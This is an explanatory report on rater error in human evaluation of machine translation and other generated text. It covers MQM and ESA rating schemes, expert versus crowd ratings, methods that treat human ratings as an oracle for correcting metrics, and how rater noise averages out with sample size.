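# Rater error in human evaluation of generated text: can expert ratings be treated as error-free, and what do agreement scores show?

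## How people rate generated text, and what counts as a rating error

In human evaluation of generated text, people judge what a computer program has written. *Text Generation* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research on such programs into five main tasks: open-ended writing, summarisation, translation, paraphrasing and question answering. Most of these tasks have no answer key. For example, a sentence usually has many good translations, and nobody can list them all in advance, so researchers ask people how good an output is.

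Researchers use the answers, called ratings, to compare systems and as the standard for testing automatic metrics, which are programs that score text without a human reader. Many studies then use the metrics alone. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) reviewed 82 papers on translation models from 2025 and found no human evaluation in 55 of them. A mistake in human ratings can therefore affect other studies, since a metric built to imitate raters may imitate their mistakes too.

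Machine translation has the most developed rating methods, largely because of the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs a contest between systems. In 2025, the organisers typically sent 18 systems per language pair to human raters (*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, 2025).

### One sentence, rated four ways

Two hypothetical systems translate the German sentence *Der Arzt riet ihr, die Tabletten nicht auf nüchternen Magen zu nehmen*, which means "The doctor advised her not to take the tablets on an empty stomach."

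- Output A: "The doctor gave her the advice to take the tablets on an empty stomach."
- Output B: "The doctor advised her not to take the tablets on a sober stomach."

Output A reads well enough but reverses the medical advice. Output B keeps the advice but translates *nüchtern* poorly. The word means "sober" when it describes a person and "empty" when it describes a stomach.

The simplest rating is a score on a scale. Under Direct Assessment, which was the usual method at WMT for years, a rater picks a number from 0 to 100. One rater might give A 30 and B 75. Another might give A 5, believing that a translation that could make a patient ill is worth almost nothing. The scores alone would not show why the two raters differ.

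In a preference rating, which is simpler still, the rater sees both outputs and picks one or calls a tie. Here the rater picks B. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that such rankings mostly show which translation is better, but not by how much. Choosing B over a dangerous mistranslation therefore counts the same as choosing it over a translation that is worse by one comma.

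Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) takes more work. Expert raters mark each fault in the translation and give it a category, such as accuracy or fluency, and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) defined the version that most later work follows. A major fault may confuse or mislead the reader and adds 5 points. A minor fault is noticeable but not misleading and adds 1. A lower total is better. Output A gets 6 points, because the lost "not" is major and the clumsy "gave her the advice" is minor. Output B has one fault, "sober stomach", and a rater who thinks any reader would guess its meaning will call it minor and add 1 point.

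Under the scheme's special rules, a minor punctuation fault carries a penalty of 0.1, and a segment (the unit of rating, usually a sentence or a paragraph) too garbled for raters to identify separate faults carries a penalty of 25. Raters mark at most five faults per segment. They can also grade a remark "neutral", with no penalty, if it reflects only their preferred style.

The weight of 5 for a major fault is partly a convention. Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of minor faults at 1, tried weights from 1 to 10 for major ones, and kept 5 because it best balanced stable system rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They did not measure how much more a major fault harms a reader than a minor one. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) later found a similar weight by having raters both mark faults and give an overall score. A weight of 4.8 best matched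 the marks to the scores.

Error Span Annotation (ESA), which that work introduced, is a simpler alternative to MQM. Raters mark errors as major or minor without categorizing them, then give an overall score from 0 to 100, with written anchors at 0 (no meaning preserved), 33, 66 and 100 (perfect). The overall score is used to compare systems, and marking errors first is meant to make raters look closely before they choose it. In Kocmi and colleagues' trial, the typical rater needed 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. ESA also doesn't require raters with MQM training.

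| Way of rating | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, 0–100 | 30 | 75 |
| Preference | loses | wins |
| MQM points (lower is better) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 |
| ESA | one major and one minor mark, then 30 | one minor mark, then 75 |

### From ratings to a verdict

To score a system, researchers have raters judge hundreds of its outputs and average the scores. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, compare two systems by subtracting one average from the other and checking whether the result is above or below zero. When raters give preferences instead of scores, the usual summary is the win rate, the share of items on which raters prefer one system's output. Careful researchers also run a significance test and call two systems tied when chance could explain the gap.

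The gaps between systems' scores can be small. In the English–German ratings of Freitag and colleagues, the best machine system averaged 2.02 MQM points per segment and the runner-up 2.25, a difference equivalent to one extra major translation error in about 22 segments. If raters missed a few more errors in one system's output than in the other's, the ranking could reverse.

### Kinds of rater error

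A rater error is a rating that differs from the one that is correct under the stated guidelines. A rating can differ from the expected one for several distinct reasons, and not every such difference is an error.

**Missed and invented faults.** A tired rater finds output A fluent and overlooks the missing "not", so A's score drops from 6 to 1 and ties with B's. A rater can also mark a correct phrase as wrong. The number of faults found depends on the rater. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had their own raters repeat part of WMT's English–Russian evaluation under the same ESA protocol. These raters marked 3.34 faults per segment, compared with 0.65 for WMT's raters, and spent about two and a half minutes on each segment instead of 34 seconds. Given the difference in time, the WMT raters probably missed many faults, but the counts don't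 show how many of the additional marks were real faults.

A **slip** occurs when a rater who knows better records the wrong rating because of a misclick, a lapse of attention or a misread instruction. If slips are equally likely on every system's output, they are random error as this report uses the term, meaning error that has no consistent direction and does not depend on which system wrote the text.

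Raters differ in severity, with some consistently strict and others consistently lenient. The six professionals who rated English–German for Freitag and colleagues gave average scores ranging from 1.69 to 2.45 points per segment, although each had about the same amount of work and the same number of segments from every system. That spread is more than three times the gap between the two best machine systems. Differences in severity have little effect on a comparison when each rater scores every system's version of a document, as these raters did, but they can distort it a lot when the work is split unevenly. Zouhar and Kocmi warn that under random assignment a pessimistic rater may happen to see one model more often.

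A rater who likes literal translations will consistently favour systems that produce them. This is differential error, because its direction depends on the system. Freitag and colleagues suspected it in WMT's original ratings of a human translation that linguists had deliberately reworded to stay far from the usual phrasing. Those ratings placed the translation last of ten, but professional translators who marked faults placed it third, ahead of every machine translation.

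Missed faults can also become differential, with raters missing more of them in one system's text than in another's. If one system writes more smoothly, inattentive raters may overlook more of its mistakes and so rate it too favourably relative to the other.

Raters can legitimately disagree about how serious a fault is. One rater may call "sober stomach" minor because the reader will smile and understand, while another calls it major because a patient might take it as a warning about alcohol. Severity under the guidelines depends on whether a reader may be misled, and both raters have applied that test. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, call this kind of disagreement "human label variation" and distinguish it from sloppiness or misunderstood instructions. The form of the question can add to the disagreement. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in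 *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, note that a rater who finds two answers reasonable but may give only one has to pick between them, so two raters with the same view can give different answers.

A rating alone does not show why the rater chose it. If one rater gives a 1 where another gives a 5, the 1 could come from an oversight, a slip, a lenient habit or a considered judgement. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore had four annotators (another word for raters) label whether one sentence follows from another and write a short explanation for every label. At least a month later, the same annotators judged all the explanations, including their own. A label counted as an error only if the annotator who gave it no longer accepted any explanation given for it.

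### What "the true rating" can mean

A rating is wrong only relative to a correct rating. The literature has three standards for deciding which rating is correct, and they can give different answers for the same sentence.

Wei and Jia define the true quality of a system as the average over infinitely many human judgments. Educational testing has a similar concept, the "universe score", which is a person's expected score across all the raters and tasks that could have been used. On Wei and Jia's definition, individual ratings vary around the true value, and the mean of enough ratings must approach it. But if nine in ten translators would overlook the missing "not" in output A, the definition oddly makes their oversight part of the true value and the careful tenth translator an outlier.

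Adjudication is another way to identify rating errors. Raters who disagree discuss their reasons and settle on a verdict, and any rating that has to change counts as an error. Once somebody points out the missing "not", everyone will presumably agree, so the nine translators' ratings count as errors. This method depends on somebody noticing the problem and on the group following the better argument rather than the most confident speaker.

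The remaining option is to define a rating error as a departure from a correct label that no one observes. This approach goes back to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, who wanted to estimate patients' "true response" from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). Each rater has a confusion matrix, a table of how often that rater gives each label when each label is the true one. For example, a rater might label 80 per cent of major faults as major, label 12 per cent as minor and miss the other 8 per cent. Statisticians estimate the tables and the hidden labels together from the raters' answers. The model assumes that, once the true label is fixed, raters' mistakes are independent of one another. Fluent sentences that mislead all the raters in the same way violate this assumption, and the model may then report the shared mistake as the true label.

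Whether expert ratings can be treated as error-free depends on what counts as the correct rating. If it is the average rating of all experts, one expert's rating is a noisy sample, and the average of a large panel is close to correct by definition. If it is an adjudicated verdict, the answer depends on how many ratings would change after a second look. If it is a hidden label, a whole panel can agree and still be wrong.

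### A rating as a sum

A simple model puts most of these influences into one line:

rating = output quality + rater severity + rater-by-system term + rater-by-item term + remainder

*Output quality* is what the rating is supposed to measure. *Rater severity* is the rater's constant tendency to score high or low, and is negative for a strict rater when higher scores are better. The *rater-by-system term* is the rater's liking or dislike for one system's output, beyond their general severity. The *rater-by-item term* is the rater's reaction to a particular input, whichever system translated it. For example, a former nurse may rate every version of the tablet sentence more harshly. The *remainder* is everything else, including slips and momentary inattention. If output B has a quality of 75 and the other four terms are −8, +3, −5 and +2, the rating is 67.

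When one rater scores two systems on the same items, severity and the rater-by-item term affect both scores equally, so they cancel in the difference. The remainder shrinks as the rater scores more items. The rater-by-system term neither cancels nor shrinks, so more items from the same rater only give a more precise estimate of a difference that still includes the rater's bias toward one system.

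Psychometricians, who study measurement by tests and ratings, have long used models related to this one, called many-facet Rasch models. In these, the terms add up to the log-odds of a rater choosing one mark over the mark below it, such as a 4 over a 3. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, fitted one to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by three experts and five crowd workers. Their model included the quality of each summary, the severity of each rater and the strictness of each rating criterion. Its predictions still had a root-mean-square error of 0.89 points on a five-point scale. Because the model had no rater-by-system or rater-by-item term, that error includes both effects as well as random noise.

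Direct evidence on the rater-by-system term is scarcer. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) reports that the relation between professional MQM scores and an automatic metric varied substantially between systems, even for a single rater. Either a rater's preference for certain systems or bias in the metric toward some of them would produce that pattern.

All models in this family estimate a rater's severity relative to the other raters, so an error that all raters share is counted in the estimated output quality instead of in anyone's severity. Using such a model on ratings alone in effect treats the average rater as correct.

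### Three views

Researchers usually check ratings by measuring agreement. Inter-annotator agreement measures how closely different raters' ratings of the same items match, and intra-annotator agreement measures how closely one rater's repeat ratings match the earlier ones. Both compare ratings only with other ratings, not with the correct ones.

Researchers have drawn three conclusions from this. Some hold that trained experts using a good protocol are accurate enough for their ratings to be treated as the truth. Others accept that single ratings are noisy but expect the noise to cancel out over hundreds of items. A third group objects to the word "noise" because they think much disagreement reflects differences of judgement, with no single correct rating.

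Part of the dispute is about what a rating is for, but much of it could be settled empirically, by finding out how often experts make mistakes they would later correct themselves, whether agreement scores can reveal all such mistakes or only those that raters don't share, and whether the mistakes affect all systems equally. The last question matters more as translation improves, because differences in rater behaviour can then outweigh the real differences between the systems being tested, as *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) warns.

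## The case for treating expert ratings as the truth

If human ratings are to be the standard for testing metrics, a professional who knows both languages seems the best person to rate a translation. The case for treating expert ratings as the truth requires only that experts' errors be small compared with the metrics' errors and with the differences researchers want to measure between systems.

### Professional translators against the contest's own ratings

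Much of the confidence in expert ratings goes back to Freitag and colleagues, who used MQM to check the human ratings from the 2020 WMT contest. They took the contest's English–German and Chinese–English test sets, of 1,418 and 2,000 segments, and picked ten translations of each. Human translators had produced three of the English–German versions and two of the Chinese–English ones. The rest came from machine systems, including all the top performers in the contest.

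Six professional translators worked on each language pair, with three of them marking the translation errors in each segment while viewing the full document. The researchers rotated the documents through all 20 possible groups of three, hid the systems' names and shuffled the systems' order for each rater. WMT's own evaluation averaged only 0.47 ratings per segment for English–German and 0.86 for Chinese–English after quality control, and it covered different documents for different systems. The Chinese–English raters were crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks), and they compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese original.

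Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a separate group of six professionals score the same translations from 0 to 6. The table shows the rank of each human translation under each method.

| Human translation | WMT's ratings | Crowd workers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| English–German A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| English–German P (reworded) | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
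| Chinese–English A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English B | 9 (last) | 7 | 2 | 2 |

Whichever method they used, the professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The margin was wide under MQM, where even the reworded German version averaged 1.41 error points per segment, against 2.02 for the best machine. For Chinese–English, the crowd workers ranked a machine system first and one of the two human translators seventh. Their scores were also closer together. For English–German, the translations they rated best and worst were 0.46 points apart, compared with 1.84 for professionals using the same scale.

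WMT's ranking of the Chinese–English systems correlated negatively with the MQM ranking. The system DiDi_NLP was second in one and ninth in the other.

The professionals' ranking is the more believable of the two. It would be surprising if a trained human translator had done worse than eight machines in 2020, and two separate groups of professionals using different methods produced nearly the same ranking. The first reason is a little circular, though. Some researchers claimed at the time that machines had caught up with human translators, and much of the evidence against that claim came from earlier ratings by professionals.

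Automatic metrics offer a check that doesn't depend on anyone's expectations about human translators. Freitag and colleagues compared the metrics' rankings of the machine systems with each set of human ratings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average tau was higher against the professionals' MQM ratings than against WMT's ratings, at 0.64 versus 0.44 for English–German and 0.44 versus 0.31 for Chinese–English. Nearly every metric agreed with the professionals more closely than WMT's human raters did. Random error in a set of ratings lowers its correlation with anything else, so these figures suggest that the professionals' ratings contained less random error than WMT's.

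The metrics support the professionals' ratings only for the machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the average English–German correlation with MQM fell to 0.12, because the metrics did not score those translations as highly as the professionals did. The metrics therefore can't confirm the professionals' most striking finding, their high ratings of the human translations.

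It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from expertise. WMT's English–German raters were researchers and translators, not crowd workers, yet the new study's ranking still differed a lot from theirs. The new study also had more ratings per segment, used the same documents for every system and made raters mark each error, and any of these could have helped. The comparison on the 0–6 scale isolates expertise better, but the professionals supplied three ratings per segment and the crowd only one.

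### English teachers against online workers

In *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, Karpinska and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap outside translation. They took 200 Reddit writing prompts, each with a story by a Reddit user, and had GPT-2, an early language model, write another story for each prompt. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, rated the stories from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability. Three English teachers did the same, rating the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later, without knowing that a machine had written the second batch.

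Many of GPT-2's stories drifted away from the prompt within a few sentences, yet workers who saw only GPT-2's stories gave them an average of 3.44 for relevance. Different workers rated the human stories on each of three days, and on one of those days the average for relevance was 3.46. The teachers gave the human stories an average of 3.82 for relevance and GPT-2's 2.54. They also rated the human stories clearly higher for coherence, 4.38 against 3.73. Three more teachers, hired through a freelance site, separated the two kinds of story in the same way.

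Some workers were barely reading. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story, they lost about 42 per cent of the ratings. One worker typically spent 13 seconds per story, though each story could run to 150 words and needed four scores.

But workers did much better when they could compare stories. A new group saw the human and GPT-2 stories for the same prompt together and gave them average relevance scores of 3.49 and 2.70, respectively. So part of the teachers' advantage was probably practice with the scale. The teachers reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use it, and each rated 400, while most workers rated one or two.

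Karpinska and colleagues recommend using experts whenever possible, and the extra cost in their study was modest. Rating 200 stories cost $144 with online workers and $187.50 with the teachers.

### Human ratings as an oracle

If expert ratings are correct, researchers can use a small number of them to measure how often a metric goes wrong, and then correct a much larger number of metric ratings. A group at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) has worked out the statistics for this.

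Their first version, by von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*, deals with metrics that only pass or fail an output. It starts from an oracle, an imagined judge who always knows whether an output is adequate. Call the share of a system's outputs that are adequate α. The metric correctly passes a share ρ of the adequate outputs and correctly fails a share η of the inadequate ones. The share of all outputs that it passes is then

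pass rate = αρ + (1 − α)(1 − η)

Suppose that 60 per cent of a system's outputs are adequate and the metric is right 70 per cent of the time on both kinds. It will pass 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 per cent. Someone who knows the pass rate and the metric's two accuracy figures can work backwards:

α = (pass rate + η − 1) / (ρ + η − 1) = 0.24 / 0.4 = 0.6

To find ρ and η, researchers need to know which outputs are adequate, and here they use human ratings in place of the oracle. Von Däniken and colleagues describe human evaluation as an example of the "error-free case". For translation, they used MQM ratings from WMT's 2021 data and counted an output as adequate only if the experts had marked no fault in it. By that standard, BLEURT, a metric trained to imitate human ratings, was right about 60 per cent of the time. BLEU, an older metric based on overlapping words, was hardly better than chance,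 at 52 per cent.

Under the no-fault rule, a single rater error can change an output's category and therefore the metric's measured accuracy. This can happen when an expert overlooks the only fault in a translation or marks a correct phrase as a minor fault. The paper acknowledges in its limitations section that human ratings are not perfect. It says that MQM ratings may be close to error-free but come with "no guarantee", and that researchers could measure the error through agreement scores.

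Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues (2023) extended the method to preferences in *Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation*. Their oracle sees an input with two outputs and always judges correctly whether the first is better, the second is better, or neither is. A metric chooses from the same three answers but makes mistakes, which the researchers describe with a confusion matrix. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

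| Metric's answer | A is truly better | Truly equal | B is truly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is better | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Equal | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B is better | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Each column adds up to 1. An error-free metric would have 1s on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and 0s everywhere else. This is called the identity matrix because multiplying by it changes nothing.

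Suppose that over 1,000 inputs system A is truly better on 300, system B is better on 400, and they are equal on 300. The metric will rate A as better about 0.75 × 300 + 0.50 × 300 + 0.30 × 400 = 495 times, and B as better about 410 times. A appears to win, even though B is better, because the metric's errors favour A. Collecting more metric ratings would only make the wrong result look more certain.

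Deriu and colleagues recover the true shares in three steps.

1. They begin with ratings from the oracle alone. If it prefers A on 40 items and B on 30, with 30 ties, the true shares are probably near 40, 30 and 30 per cent, but a sample of 100 leaves some doubt. They express that doubt as a probability distribution over all the possible shares (a Dirichlet distribution), which narrows as ratings accumulate.
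2. They add the metric's ratings. With the true shares written as **p** and the confusion matrix as **μ**, the metric's expected shares are **μp**. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to values of **p** that would make the observed metric ratings likely.
3. In practice nobody knows **μ** either. They estimate it from items that both the metric and the oracle have rated, and carry the uncertainty about each entry through to the result.

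Finally, the researchers draw many possible values of **p** from the resulting distribution. They declare A the better system if its share of wins is larger than B's in more than 97.5 per cent of the draws, and B the better system if this happens in fewer than 2.5 per cent. Otherwise, they leave the pair undecided and collect another batch of human ratings for it.

The tests covered chatbots, news summaries and English–German translation. Without correction, the metrics matched the verdict of the full human evaluation for only about half of the pairs of systems, and picked the opposite winner for 7 to 19 per cent. With the correction, no metric picked the opposite winner. The procedure reached the human verdict for about 90 per cent of the chatbot and summary pairs and 65 per cent of the translation pairs, using between a third and a half of the human ratings. Most of the saving came from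 collecting no further ratings for pairs that were already settled. For translation, the same batch procedure needed 34 per cent of the human ratings even without a metric.

All of these success rates measure agreement with the full set of human ratings, so by definition the human evaluation can't be wrong. In the first step, the only uncertainty about human ratings comes from having too few of them. With enough ratings, the distribution converges on whatever the raters reported, including any error they share. In the third step, every disagreement between metric and rater counts as the metric's mistake. If a translator overlooked the missing "not" in the sentence about the tablets and preferred the dangerous version, a metric that caught the omission would be scored as less accurate.

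In their limitations section, Deriu and colleagues acknowledge making the "strong assumption that human ratings are equivalent to the oracle". They defend it for the summaries and translations because experts rated them, so the ratings "can be seen as close to oracle ratings". They leave the uncertainty of human evaluation to future work and add that modelling it "is not trivial".

The researchers did take some account of rater error in the chatbot data, which came from Mechanical Turk. Three workers judged each pair of replies, and the researchers used a program called MACE to combine their answers, giving more weight to workers it estimated to be more trustworthy. For the summaries, they averaged the scores of three experts. Treating the two groups differently makes sense if experts rarely err, but the paper doesn't measure how often they do.

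### The same group's later work

The group's later papers still use human ratings as the standard. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) measures whether a metric's mistakes favour one system. Suppose human raters prefer system A on 100 items, prefer system B on another 100, and call 100 more ties. A metric agrees with them on all but ten items, where it prefers A and the raters prefer B. According to the metric, A leads by 110 to 90. Dividing the change in the lead, 20, by the ten disagreements gives a score of 2, the maximum favouritism.

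That calculation is valid only if the raters are right about the ten items. If they had overlooked serious faults in the second system's output on all ten, they would be favouring that system and the metric would be correct. Von Däniken and colleagues know that people have criticised human ratings, but treat the ratings as "the unbiased ground truth" to keep the discussion simple. They note that the same score could compare two sets of human ratings, and they leave cases where the assumption fails to future work.

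*A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (Von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) tests whether the same metric score means the same thing for different systems. In WMT's 2023 Chinese–English data, a score of 0.7 from the metric XCOMET corresponded to an average expert rating of −5.2 for the system the experts ranked highest and −10.2 for the one they ranked lowest. (The ratings are MQM penalties with a minus sign, so closer to zero is better.) The paper attributes the difference to the metric, but experts who were stricter with the weaker system than its faults deserved would create the same pattern. The five-point gap equals one major fault per segment, so rater bias probably doesn't explain most of it, but the method can't show how much it does explain.

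None of this work adds a model of human error. In an article introducing a three-year project that began in January 2024, Deriu and Cieliebak write that human evaluations can be inconsistent because raters agree so little. They still plan to model the mistakes of metrics with respect to human evaluation. The project's web page, ZHAW's *Unified Model for Evaluation of Text Generation Systems (UniVal)*, likewise describes only the metrics as "error-prone". The publication list on ZHAW's page *Dr. Jan Milan Deriu* runs into 2026 and has no title about errors by human raters. Titles don't show everything a paper covers, but the extension promised in 2023 does not seem to have appeared.

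### Better raters can still be inaccurate

The case for treating expert ratings as "close to oracle ratings" therefore depends on studies that compare experts with other raters. These studies show that experts are better, but not that they rarely make mistakes.

Telling human from machine translation was an easy test in 2020, at least for someone who read carefully. In the English–German data, human translation A averaged 0.91 fault points and the best machine 2.02. If the professionals had overlooked 30 per cent of the fault points in both, the true averages would be 1.30 and 2.89, and the human translation would still score much better. Since professionals could miss that many and still pass this test, passing it is weak evidence that the same ratings can separate the two best machine systems, which were only 0.23 points apart.

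The two groups of professionals also agreed much less about single segments than about whole systems. Freitag and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.5 (again Kendall's tau) between the 0–6 scores and the MQM scores for individual segments. Without ties, that would mean the two groups ordered three out of four pairs of segments the same way. Some of the disagreement must come from the methods, since marking faults and giving a general impression are different tasks. But the two sets of ratings can't both be the oracle, and Deriu and colleagues' method relies on human ratings of individual items to estimate a metric's mistakes.

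Strictness varied even more among the Chinese–English experts than among the English–German ones. Freitag and colleagues put the Chinese–English raters within 30 per cent of the mean and the English–German raters within 20 per cent, although the strictest English–German rater was 23 per cent above the mean. The most lenient Chinese–English rater averaged 3.50 points per segment and the strictest 6.27, a wider range than that of the eight machine systems, which averaged between 5.03 and 5.85. Each rater saw only about half of the documents, so harder documents may account for some of the spread, but the researchers had expected the raters' averages to be similar. They suggest that the harder language pair left more room for ambiguity.

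These differences largely cancel out in the ranking, but they matter when researchers want to measure a system's absolute quality. Under the no-fault rule of von Däniken and colleagues, for example, a stricter team would rate fewer of every system's translations as adequate, and the estimate of α would fall even though the translations had not changed.

Freitag and colleagues also calculated that an evaluation needs about 951 ratings per system for English–German, and 3,720 for Chinese–English, to reach an expected correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from all of their MQM ratings. These numbers are useful for planning. But because the calculation took their full data set as the ground truth, it estimates only how many ratings are needed to reproduce the six translators' ranking, which may itself be wrong.

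Measuring how often experts err requires rechecking their ratings. Karpinska and colleagues asked two of the teachers to re-rate the 60 cases on which they had disagreed most, without showing them their earlier scores. In about 20 per cent of the cases, one of the teachers contradicted their own earlier rating, which the researchers attributed to honest lapses of judgement. After discussion, the two agreed on 80 per cent of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in strictness. Because these were the most disputed cases, the teachers' overall rate of lapses was probably lower. The teachers' average ratings had also clearly separated human stories from GPT-2's despite including these lapses.

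## The case that rating noise averages out

The teachers' lapses did little damage because each teacher rated 400 stories, and a story mistakenly scored too high can offset one scored too low. On the statistical view of human evaluation, raters don't have to be experts and single ratings can be quite poor, as long as researchers collect enough ratings and the mistakes don't tend to push scores in one direction.

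Wei and Jia develop this view in detail for generated text. They define a system's true quality as the mean of infinitely many ratings, so any real evaluation only estimates it. The estimate can be off by chance, depending on which sentences are in the test set and which scores the raters give.

### Two sources of variation

The ratings of one system vary partly because some of its outputs are better than others, and partly because raters give different scores to the same output. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, separated the two. They call the variance of the outputs' true scores σ_f², where an output's true score is the mean of endless ratings of it. The variance among ratings of the same output, averaged over outputs, is σ_a². If researchers draw n outputs at random and collect one independent rating for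 each, then

variance of the mean rating = (σ_f² + σ_a²) / n

Both kinds of variation shrink as n grows, so the average can be accurate even if hardly any single rating is.

To estimate the two variances, Chaganty and colleagues collected 10,000 Mechanical Turk ratings of news summaries and answers to questions. When workers rated the overall quality of summaries on a three-point scale, rater noise and real variation between summaries each had a variance of 0.28, so noise made up half of the total. For fluency, noise made up slightly more than half. Noise was much lower when workers corrected each summary and the researchers measured how much they had changed, with a variance of 0.07 against 0.18 for real variation between summaries.

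Wei and Jia use this split to define a "perfect annotator", an imaginary rater who gives every output its true score. For this rater σ_a² is zero, but the scores still vary because the outputs vary in quality. With only a few outputs, even a perfect annotator can rate the worse system higher if the sample happens to favor it.

A "perfect" annotator can still be wrong, because the true score is the average score real raters would give, including any oversight that most of them share. Wei and Jia describe the perfect annotator in their translation data as a noiseless crowd worker.

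The table shows the spread of ratings in the two datasets they used, WMT's evaluations of translations into English (rated from 0 to 100) and SummEval's set of summaries (rated from 1 to 5). All figures except those in the last column are standard deviations (the square roots of the variances).

| Ratings | Single rating | Rater noise | Perfect annotator | Ordinary ratings worth one perfect rating |
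|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2016 | 30.0 | 17.5 | 24.4 | 1.5 |
| WMT 2017 | 29.7 | 23.0 | 18.8 | 2.5 |
| WMT 2018 | 28.2 | 19.6 | 20.3 | 1.9 |
| WMT 2019 | 28.8 | 21.4 | 19.3 | 2.2 |
| SummEval, experts | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 1.2 |
| SummEval, crowd workers | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 1.7 |

Rater noise accounts for about 17 per cent of the variance in the SummEval experts' ratings and 41 per cent in the crowd workers'. Experts seem less noisy, but a researcher could make up for the crowd workers' extra noise by buying more ratings.

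### How fast the noise shrinks

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. For the mean of n independent ratings, it is the standard deviation of a single rating divided by √n. For the difference between the mean ratings of two systems rated on separate items, it is √2 times larger.

Suppose that system B is truly one point better than system A on the 100-point scale, and that ratings vary as much as they did at WMT in 2019. Assuming that the estimated difference follows a normal distribution, the formula gives these results:

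| Ratings per system | Standard error, ordinary raters | Chance that A appears better | Standard error, perfect annotator | Chance that A appears better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.07 | 40% | 2.73 | 36% |
| 400 | 2.04 | 31% | 1.36 | 23% |
| 1,600 | 1.02 | 16% | 0.68 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.7% | 0.27 | 0.01% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many ratings. With 100 ratings per system, researchers do little better than chance at picking the better of two systems, and eliminating rater noise would hardly help.

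Researchers usually also want a statistically significant result. The chance of getting one when a real difference exists is the study's power, and a common target is 80 per cent. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give the example of a chatbot that 65 per cent of people prefer to another. A study that asks 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80 per cent of the time. One that asks 25 will do so only about 30 per cent of the time, and when it does, it will usually exaggerate the preference, because a sample of 25 has to be unusually lopsided to reach significance.

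For a 5 per cent false-positive rate and 95 per cent power, the standard formula for the number of ratings per system is

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 1.645)² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of a rating and d is the true difference between the systems. With the perfect annotator's 2019 standard deviation and a one-point difference, n is about 9,650. Wei and Jia conclude that detecting such a difference takes at least 10,000 perfect judgements. Ordinary raters would have to supply about 21,600. One point is not an absurdly small difference to care about, since fewer than three points separated the top five Chinese–English systems in 2019. A three-point difference is nine times cheaper to detect, at about 2,400 ordinary ratings per system.

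These numbers are somewhat pessimistic, because they assume the two systems translate different sentences. If both translate the same ones, a hard sentence lowers both scores, so its effect on the difference partly cancels out. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, measured this effect in six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Using different sentences increased the variance of the estimated difference by 16 to 18 per cent in the two datasets with plain 0–100 scores, and more than doubled it in the three with MQM ratings. The older WMT ratings were also plain scores, so using the same sentences would probably have reduced the 10,000 only modestly.

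Most studies are much smaller than this. Noise may average out with enough ratings, but many published evaluations collect far too few. Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons in 41 papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing. In 69 per cent of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer. The most common design had three workers and 100 items, and simulations based on several large datasets showed that it lacked the statistical power to detect differences between systems smaller than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with unusually consistent ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 on 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

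### How often the human evaluation picks the wrong system

WMT's own evaluations were much larger. Wei and Jia used 261 translation systems from the 2016 to 2019 contests, each with between 1,312 and 5,612 ratings from crowd workers and researchers. They paired systems that competed in the same year and language pair, which gave 1,324 comparisons. SummEval provided another 136 comparisons among 17 summarisation systems, with 100 summaries per system and three expert ratings per summary.

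Nobody can collect endless ratings, so the error rate was estimated with the bootstrap, which treats the existing data as the whole population. The method repeatedly draws random samples from the data, with replacement, and counts how often a sample's winner differs from the true winner, meaning the system that wins in most samples. On average, the human evaluation picked the wrong winner in 4.7 per cent of the WMT translation pairs (about 62 of 1,324) and 4.5 per cent of the SummEval summarisation pairs (about six of 136).

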